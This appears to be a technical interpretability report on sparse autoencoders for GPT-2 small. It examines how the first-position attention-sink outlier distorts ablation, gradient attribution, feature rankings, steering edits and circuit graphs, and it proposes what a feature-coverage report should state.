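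Delisle and Tan's edits to PC1 do not necessarily contradict this robustness, because the edit that raised the loss also disturbed ordinary positions. GPT-2's loss rose by about 0.8 when they replaced the PC1 coefficient after block 6 with its overall mean, but hardly changed when they used the mean for each position. The overall mean includes the outliers, so using it moves every ordinary vector by about 42, a large change for vectors that typically lie about 65 from their mean.

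Much of the increase in loss may therefore come from the shift at ordinary positions. The published figures do not separate the effect of this shift from the effect of removing the outlier, and the two experiments edited different layers. Splicing in the SAEs trained without outliers showed that a bad replacement can still do harm.

Delisle and Tan also tried restoring PC1 after removing it from an early MLP's output. In GPT-2, removal did no harm, and the loss after restoring the coefficient at block 6 was 3.927. In Llama-3.1-8B, where removal had badly damaged the predictions, restoring the coefficient at block 16 lowered the loss only from 10.910 to 10.819. The intervening blocks had evidently done most of the damage by then, so a restoration patch that fails in Llama doesn't show that the outlier was unimportant.

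### Why gradients underestimate the outlier

Gradient attribution assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the original activation and its replacement. Layer normalization makes this a poor assumption for a very long vector. A function with two coordinates is enough to show the problem:

f(x) = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²)

The function f(x) = x₁/‖x‖ divides the first coordinate by the vector's length, much as layer normalization does. At x = (3000, 65), f is 0.9998, and setting x₁ to zero reduces it to 0. But small changes in x₁ near 3,000 hardly affect f, so the gradient gives an estimated fall of only 0.0005.

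Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient along a straight path from the replacement to the original activation. The number of steps matters because nearly all the change in f happens at the start of the path. In this example, f reaches 95% of its final value by x₁ = 195, which is 6.5% of the way along the path.

| Original activation | True fall in f | Gradient at the original point | Integrated, 16 steps | Integrated, 128 steps |
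|---|---|---|---|---|
| (65, 65) | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (3000, 65) | 1.00 | 0.0005 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The simple gradient is wrong by a factor of two for an ordinary vector and misses nearly all of the effect for the outlier. A gradient-based map of GPT-2 could therefore show the component that writes the outlier as irrelevant to the sink. Anyone who uses integrated gradients should check that the attributions add up to the actual change in the output. Delisle and Tan started with 16 intervals and doubled the number, up to 128, until the sum was within 1% of that change and the feature ranking had stopped changing.

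### Feature rankings depend on the replacement

The same choices apply when a researcher removes one SAE feature at a time. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of their GPT-2 SAEs in several ways and checked how many of the top 50 recurred in another training run:

| How the ranking measures importance | Standard SAE | PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Mean ablation | 4.0% | 71.5% |
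| Gradient times activation | 12.5% | 83.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.0% | 82.0% |
| Resampling at every token | 4.0% | 77.5% |
| Resampling only where the feature fires | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| The same, from similar positions | 87.0% | 89.0% |

For the standard SAE, most methods select features that are much less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. Resampling a feature only where it fires reverses this result without changing the SAE.

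The explanation lies in the tiles, whose components outside PC1 cancel. In the earlier two-tile example, each tile had a coefficient of 3,000 and contributed 2,598 in a direction that the other cancelled. Suppose that these tiles fire only at first positions, which make up one token in 71:

| Replacement for one tile's coefficient at the first position | New coefficient | Length left uncancelled |
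|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2,598 |
| Mean over all tokens | 42 | 2,562 |
| Random value from all tokens | 0 in 70 of 71 cases | 2,598 in those cases |
| Value from another first position, 1% lower | 2,970 | 26 |

The first three replacements remove the tile at the one position where it is active, which breaks the cancellation. The last replacement keeps the cancellation nearly intact because the outlier varies little between texts. The tile then has little measured importance, and other features take its place in the ranking.

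GPT-2's SAEs appear to fit this example reasonably well, because nearly all their tiles fire at outlier positions and few fire elsewhere. Leaving the first position out of the ranking improves the results, which is further evidence that the problem arises there.

The first-position outlier also affects gradient methods, even though they remove nothing. These methods are nearly insensitive to changes along the outlier's direction, but they do pick up changes perpendicular to it. Two tiles that cancel each other therefore receive large attributions of opposite sign. Delisle and Tan summed absolute values, so both tiles counted as important.

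Resampling only where a feature fires is a narrower test than ablation, because it measures only whether the feature's strength matters when it is active. A feature with about the same strength whenever it is active could score close to zero even if GPT-2 depends on it. The method also works less well in some other models. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% of the standard SAE's top 50 recurred under this ranking, compared with 95.5% with bypass.

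### Using the top features to change a verb

The choice of ranking also matters when the aim is to switch GPT-2 between "is" and "are". To test this switch, Delisle and Tan built 32,000 prompts from ten sentence templates, 40 subject nouns and 20 distractors (other nouns in the sentence), using both the singular and plural forms of each noun.

From each top 50, they chose five features that best moved the prediction towards the other verb on a separate set of examples. They then edited the activation h at every token:

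h′ = h + λ Σⱼ [zⱼ(donor) − zⱼ(original)] dⱼ

The donor is the prompt with the other subject, zⱼ is the coefficient of feature j, and dⱼ is its direction. Setting λ = 1 copies the donor's coefficients, and λ = 2 doubles the change. An edit succeeded if it switched the verb when the donor had a different subject and left it unchanged when only the distractor differed.

In a second test, they edited the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation and chose features directly by their success rate. The table gives the percentage of successful edits in both tests:

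| Source of the features | One feature, λ = 1 | Five features, λ = 1 | Five features, λ = 2 | Second test, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard top 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 50 without PC1-aligned features | 8.7 | 9.0 | 49.4 | 34.3 |
| PC1 bypass top 50 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 48.7 | 26.4 |
| Random active features | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not reported |

The standard top 50 features did no better than random ones. The basic patching result suggests why. If both sentences start with the same token, a feature that fires only at the first position has the same coefficient in both. The difference in the formula is then zero, and copying the coefficient doesn't change the verb, even though removing the feature can cause great damage.

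A single feature accounts for nearly all the success of the five-feature edit. When Delisle and Tan replaced the chosen features with their closest matches in another SAE, the success rate for the ranking without aligned features stayed between 8.6% and 8.9%, so the edit doesn't depend on one training run. The standard features had no close matches, with an average cosine similarity of 0.126.

Better rankings also helped on another task, in which GPT-2 must identify the person who receives something in a sentence. Success rose from 0.4% with the standard top 50 to 12.3% without aligned features and 9.9% with bypass, though these rates are still low. Better rankings didn't help Pythia-160M in the first agreement test, where every ranking scored zero.

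### What circuit tools can hide

Circuit tools apply patching or gradient attribution to many components and connect the important ones in a graph. According to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), existing discovery methods treat a component as equally relevant at every position. In GPT-2, a zero-ablation score for the MLP in block 2 would then combine the effect of removing its output at ordinary tokens with the effect of removing the outlier. The paper extends edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to score the connections between components, to score different positions separately. It also groups tokens with similar roles across examples. Giving the first position its own group would keep the outlier's effects separate from those of other tokens.

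Other tools build graphs from learned features. The sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, as *what is the functional role of sae errors* explains, write each activation as

a = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + ε

where ε is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, shown in the graph as an error node. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library, uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Its graphs include active features, error nodes and input tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses this kind of graph, calculates a source's direct effect by multiplying the vector it writes by the gradient at that point. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that adding the error back preserves the original MLP outputs.

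By these definitions, anything the dictionary misses at the first position goes into an error node. That node could be very large if the dictionary was trained without the first position. In the GPT-2 SAEs trained without outliers, the error at outlier positions was typically larger than the outlier. The features and the error node would then make large contributions that mostly cancel, and a reader could mistake both for important parts of the computation. With GPT-2 transcoders, this would most likely happen at the MLPs that write or remove the outlier.

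A tool's code can also treat index 0 as an exception, and each option hides something different:

| Treatment of the first position | What the graph contains there | What a reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Features and error kept | Feature nodes and an error node | Whether large contributions reflect the text or only rebuild a constant |
| Features set to zero, error kept | One error node that holds the whole output | Which features of the first token later positions use |
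| Features and error both removed | At most the input token | How much the first position's MLP outputs contribute |

To find out which case applies, a user can list every node at index 0 before pruning and compare the list with the dictionary's raw coefficients at that position. After pruning, a node may be missing only because it fell below a cutoff. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential features.

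Scores at index 0 also depend on what the tool compares activations with. If it scores nodes by the difference between two prompts with the same BOS token, every node at index 0 scores zero. If it compares activations with zero, the constant vector at index 0 can score high whatever the task.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that attribution graphs also hold attention fixed at the weights from the original run. A graph can therefore show what a head copies from the first position but not why the head attends there, and no treatment of index 0 can fix this. With a constant BOS token, the value vector the head copies is also constant.

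An attribution graph that treats attention patterns as fixed leaves out an important way for a feature to affect GPT-2. Suppose a feature makes a head move its attention from an earlier word to the first position. The head then writes less about that word, but the graph shows only a weak connection from the word and no connection from the feature that caused the shift. Removing the first position may also appear to have little effect, because the graph's calculation doesn't redistribute the attention that position received.

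The Transformer Circuits Thread article on the method warns that the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original, so researchers need to check a graph with interventions. For questions about the sink, the intervention has to let GPT-2 recalculate its attention weights, because a test with fixed weights would miss changes in attention, as the graph does.

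## Whether leaving the first position out undermines claims of complete feature coverage

A catalogue of GPT-2's features that leaves out the first position is incomplete, because GPT-2 uses the vector there. The missing vector is easy to store exactly but harder to explain, and training an SAE on it probably helps little. Existing catalogues also have larger gaps at ordinary positions.

### What complete coverage would mean

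A feature catalogue is a set of SAE features with a description of what each one responds to. To cover GPT-2 small completely, it would have to meet four conditions:

- The features rebuild the activations at every layer and position, with nothing copied from the original model.
- GPT-2 makes nearly the same predictions when the reconstructions replace all these activations at once.
- The predictions match at each position, not only on average.
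- Each description correctly predicts when its feature fires.

The two conditions on predictions amount to

KL(pₜ ‖ p̂ₜ) ≤ ε for every position t

where pₜ is GPT-2's original prediction, p̂ₜ is its prediction with the reconstructions in place, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ε is a small tolerance chosen in advance.

Bloom tested a weaker version by inserting one SAE at a time. If the twelve resulting increases in loss added up, inserting all the SAEs together would raise GPT-2's loss by about 1.7. A commenter suspected that the errors might add up even faster. Bloom replied that he had seen errors from earlier layers propagate, but had not measured performance with more than one SAE inserted.

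### What the makers of the catalogues claimed

Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists eight releases, most of them SAEs. The makers of the best-known ones claimed much less than complete coverage.

The word "all" in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* refers to layers, not features. Bloom called the reconstruction "fairly good" and wrote that he and his collaborators "haven't yet extensively analyzed these dictionaries". He also suggested that a sparse dictionary might not be able to describe some features well, and asked how anyone would know. When a commenter objected that the increase in loss was substantial, Bloom proposed saying only that the scores were good compared with his own earlier results.

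Gao and colleagues argue that SAEs must be very large "to recover all relevant features", but they do not say that their own SAEs do so. They checked for 61 properties chosen in advance, such as sentiment and the language of a text. Their formulas for how error falls with SAE size fitted better with a term for error that remains at any size. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or even unstructured noise.

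For the GPT-2 attention-output SAEs, Kissane and colleagues based their remark that name-predicting features are common on "shallow investigations" of 30 random features.

Leaving out the first position therefore doesn't contradict anything these researchers claimed. It matters if someone searches a catalogue, finds no feature for some behaviour, and concludes that GPT-2 has none.

### How little a complete list would take

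With a fixed BOS token, a complete list needs only one first-position vector per layer. For the inputs to the twelve blocks, that is 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers.

Information from the first position reaches later positions only through attention. Each of GPT-2's 144 heads computes one key and one value there, each made of 64 numbers. A table of 144 × 2 × 64 = 18,432 numbers therefore contains everything that later positions can receive from the first one, and no sparse dictionary could be more accurate than this table.

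Without a BOS token, the list needs up to 50,257 vectors per layer, one for each possible first token. Anyone can produce it by running GPT-2 on each token alone. The vectors for one layer contain 38.6 million numbers, about as many as there are encoder and decoder weights in one of Bloom's SAEs (37.7 million). The vectors for all twelve layers contain 463 million, nearly four times the number of parameters in GPT-2 small.

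That list would be exact but would hardly simplify anything. Storing one average vector per layer and compressing each token's small deviation from it might work better. A researcher could also train a separate SAE on the deviations, where the outlier would no longer dominate, though this is untested.

The right list for a model depends partly on how its developers trained it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models trained with a BOS token always in the first position lose the sink without it, while models trained without one form a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first. GPT-2 behaves like the second group, so a catalogue made without a BOS token has to account for a sink at any token that can start a text.

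### What heads look like without the first position

The case for a serious gap starts from how often later positions use this vector. Ignoring the other 63 numbers in each query and key would be an obvious omission, but ignoring one position can distort a head's behaviour just as badly. The weight that a head at position i gives to the first position is

αᵢ₀ = exp(qᵢ·k₀/8) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/8)

where qᵢ is the query at position i, kⱼ is the key at position j, and 8 is the square root of the key's length.

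Suppose a head can attend to the first position and 30 words. The first position has a score of 4 after the division by 8, and every word has a score of 0. Then one word matches what the head looks for, and its score rises to 6:

| Case | First position | Matching word | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 65% | None | 35% |
| One match | 11% | 83% | 6% |
| No match, first position ignored | Not counted | None | 100% |
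| One match, first position ignored | Not counted | 93% | 7% |

In the full calculation, a match makes the head attend far more to the words. If the first position is missing, the words always receive 100% of the attention, so the head never seems to switch off. An explanation built only from features at later positions would also fail to show the head switching off.

Attention heads' ability to switch off may be important for the whole model. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that models use the attention sink at the first position to avoid over-mixing, in which attention blends too much information from different tokens. If that is right, the first position helps control how much information later tokens exchange, even though its own vector carries no information about the text.

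However, the missing vector doesn't determine when a head switches off. With a fixed BOS token, k₀ is constant, so any change in αᵢ₀ comes from the query or from the keys of other tokens. A regression by Delisle and Tan supports this. It used GPT-2's activation at a later position to predict how much attention that position gives to the first token in the next layer, averaged over heads, and explained 89.6% of the variance on new articles. Removing PC1 from the activation left the figure unchanged, and PC1 alone explained none of the variance.

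A catalogue of features from later positions could therefore contain most of what determines the timing, and needs only the stored keys to complete the calculation. However, the average could hide differences between heads, and the regression used full activations, not SAE features. Repeating the regression with SAE reconstructions would measure how much of this information the features keep.

GPT-2's later layers can also work without the sink. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 retrained to use sparse attention. In that version, attention to the BOS token falls sharply after layer 2 and is close to zero from layer 5 onwards, while in ordinary GPT-2 it stays high. The retrained version is a different model, however, so a catalogue of the original model's features still has to account for the sink.

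### Why a stored vector is not an explanation

A commenter under Bloom's post argued that perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good explanation. For a single token, a network's activations lie along one line. A researcher could call that line a feature, reconstruct it perfectly and connect it to the next layer's line with one number. The commenter called such explanations nonsense because they would fail on other inputs. Another researcher agreed that the vector at position 0 depends only on the first token, but did not see how the objection applied to much SAE research, where explanations generalise beyond the examples used to find them.

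Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own direction, but its features would have no useful structure.

The objection is weaker for the first position than for ordinary text. A lookup table normally fails on inputs it has no entry for, but at the first position one entry covers every possible input if sequences always start with the same token, and 50,257 entries do if any token can come first. The table fails only when someone changes the model or edits the vector, because it doesn't specify which parts of the vector attract attention and which affect the output.

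An SAE is poorly suited to finding the parts of a constant vector, because it separates features using differences between many activations. If two properties sometimes occur apart, a sparse dictionary can give each its own direction. A constant vector has no such differences, so training can split it in many equally good ways. The "tiles" that GPT-2's TopK SAEs use to rebuild PC1 are an example of such a split.

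Descriptions of these features can also be poor. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature fires in new text. A score of 0.5 means guessing:

| GPT-2 features described | Qwen describes, Mistral predicts | Mistral describes, Qwen predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most important, standard SAE | 0.470 | 0.665 |
| 100 random, standard SAE | 0.753 | 0.714 |
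| 100 most important, PC1 bypass | 0.727 | 0.715 |

When Qwen wrote the descriptions, the ones for the standard SAE's most important features, many of which are tiles, were useless. The gap between these features and random ones is much smaller when the models swap roles, so the low score partly reflects which model wrote or used the descriptions. Even so, training on the first position doesn't guarantee a usable explanation of it.

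The model's weights are a better place than SAE features to look for an explanation of the first position. Ran-Milo and colleagues used the weights to explain much, but not all, of the attention sink, without an SAE. Filling the gap in a feature catalogue requires finishing that analysis, not adding more SAE features.

### Catalogued features that involve position

Some catalogues contain a feature for the first position. Gao and colleagues found one that recurred in their SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It takes nearly the same value at every first token. It also takes smaller values at some other tokens, and they conjecture that these are interference. Another feature points in the opposite direction.

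This feature is unlikely to exist just to absorb the outlier's length, because Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to length 1 before training. It probably represents a real direction that marks the first position, but that doesn't establish that attention heads use the direction to form the sink.

A researcher could test this by splitting the first position's advantage in attention among the features. For a feature with coefficient zⱼ and direction dⱼ, the contribution in one head is

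contributionⱼ = zⱼ b_Q · (dⱼW_K) / σ

where b_Q is the query bias, W_K is the key matrix with the layer normalization's scale folded in, and σ is the standard deviation at the first position. The coefficients must be in GPT-2's original units and the directions centred. A feature that describes the sink should supply much of the total in many heads, and removing it should reduce attention to the first position when GPT-2 recalculates its weights. Tiles could instead make large contributions that cancel and change from one training run to the next.

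Labels do not reliably identify such features. Neuronpedia labels feature 4096 of Bloom's block 10 SAE "references to beginning or starting points". The feature fires on 0.123% of tokens, while first positions make up 0.78% of the 128-token texts used for its page, so it could fire at no more than 16% of first positions. The words it promotes include "outset", "sidelines" and "waist", so it more likely responds to phrases such as "from the".

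Feature 16616 of the block 9 SAE has two automatic labels on Neuronpedia. One describes the ordinal position "first" within a sentence, and the other describes references to the word "first". Neither label is evidence of a feature for the start of the input.

Search settings can also hide the right feature. Neuronpedia's page for the block 6 SAE has a switch for hiding the BOS token and a density threshold, shown at 0.75%. A feature that fires at the first position of every 128-token text has a density of at least 0.78%, so the search would exclude it if it leaves out features above that threshold.

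When every text begins with the same BOS token, the same features are active at the first position each time, so running the SAE once on that position's activation vector is a simpler way to find them all. Comparing each feature's coefficient there with its values on ordinary text then separates features specific to the first position from those that happen to overlap with the outlier.

### Why general position features do not fill the gap

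*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, it found features that track a token's distance from the start of the input, a paragraph or a sentence. These features describe gradual changes in position rather than marking the first position.

The selection method would probably miss a pure first-position feature. If the feature fired only at index 0, it would be active on 0.8% of tokens in a 128-token text, far below the 10% threshold. The method also required a rank correlation of at least 0.4 with position, measured over 1,024 tokens, and a direction that only separates index 0 from the rest would have a correlation of about 0.05. Most of the taxonomy comes from Gemma Scope, which was trained without start tokens.

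Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that some frequent features lie mostly in directions that have little direct effect on the next-token scores. Removing some of these features changed how uncertain the model was, while removing others had almost no effect. They speculate that the features whose removal had almost no effect may track other signals, perhaps including the attention sink.

Their main evidence that frequent features are real is an experiment that removed the directions these features span and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no frequent features. This is good evidence that the activations contain something in those directions, but it doesn't validate each feature. GPT-2's tiles also disappear when PC1 bypass removes the outlier's direction, even though the choice of tiles is largely arbitrary.

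They also found that frequent features tend to come in opposite pairs, in GPT-2 as well as Gemma. Each pair represents positive and negative values along one line. A catalogue can therefore contain more features than the separate quantities it describes, so a raw feature count is a poor measure of coverage.

### How the gap compares with others

The size of the omission depends on what a researcher counts:

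| Quantity in GPT-2 small | Share at the first position |
|---|---|
| Positions in a 128-token text | 0.8% |
| Variance in a 128-token text | About 94% |
| Attention from later tokens, averaged over blocks 3 to 10 | 56% |
| Variation between texts with the same BOS token | 0% |

Measuring coverage by the share of variance explained exaggerates the effect of leaving out the first position, because layer normalization removes most of the outlier's length. But attention heads attend to that position so often that counting it as just one position among many understates the effect. A single coverage percentage would not show how much the result depends on the measure used.

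Storing the first-position vectors exactly would still leave other gaps in coverage. With 64 active features, Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs left 12% to 33% of the content variance unexplained across the models they compared. In GPT-2, they left about 14% unexplained, spread over positions that carry the text's content.

The features also vary between training runs. With PC1 bypass, only 44% to 68% of a dictionary's features recurred in another run, and GPT-2 was at the bottom of that range. If GPT-2 had a fixed list of features and each run found a random sample of them, the recurrence rate would estimate the share of the list that one run finds, about 44%. The true share could be lower, because features that are easy to find recur more often. The estimate also assumes that a single correct list exists, which these experiments don't establish.

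An SAE can score highly on recovered loss and still leave a large gap between the model's behaviour with and without it. Gao and colleagues inserted a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the activations to zero, but the resulting loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Training on short texts can leave out far more positions than masking the first one. Bloom's SAEs were trained on 128-token texts, which left out 87.5% of GPT-2's positions, compared with 0.1% for a mask on index 0.

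### What a coverage report should contain

A useful report separates what the features explain from what the model receives unchanged. The last column applies this to Bloom's release, which came out before most of the work on outliers in SAEs:

| Item to report | Why it matters | Bloom's release |
|---|---|---|
| BOS setting and exact mask | Identifies the vectors that training left out | Not stated in the post |
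| Text lengths in training and evaluation | Reveals gaps at later positions | 128 tokens for both |
| Total and content FVU, with and without masked positions | Separates the outlier from ordinary text | One variance-explained score per layer |
| Loss after splicing at every position | Measures the full cost of using the SAE's output | One loss per layer, with no mask stated |
| Loss with masked positions passed through | Measures the SAE where it is meant to work | Not reported separately |
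| Loss with the SAEs at all layers inserted together | Tests whether errors build up | Not tested |
| Everything copied from the original model | Identifies parts without an interpretation | None stated |
| Share of features that recur in another run | Tests whether the list is stable | Not reported |
| Accuracy of descriptions on new text | Tests whether the labels explain the features | Selected examples in the post |

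Bloom himself suggested training many SAEs on the same model and comparing them, as biologists repeat DNA sequencing to check their results.

The list of copied parts should include masked vectors, saved vector lengths, any PC1 coefficient that bypasses the dictionary, and any reconstruction error added back. Copying a fixed first-position vector matters little, but copying a separate number from every token matters more because it could carry information about the text.

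Scores on ordinary tokens and scores over all tokens are both necessary. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs trained without outliers had a content FVU of 0.134 on ordinary tokens but 76.9 over all tokens.

An accurate claim for such an SAE might be: "These features reconstruct GPT-2's activations after block 6 at positions 1 to 127, in texts that begin with an end-of-text token. The vector at position 0 is stored exactly, and the features do not explain it."
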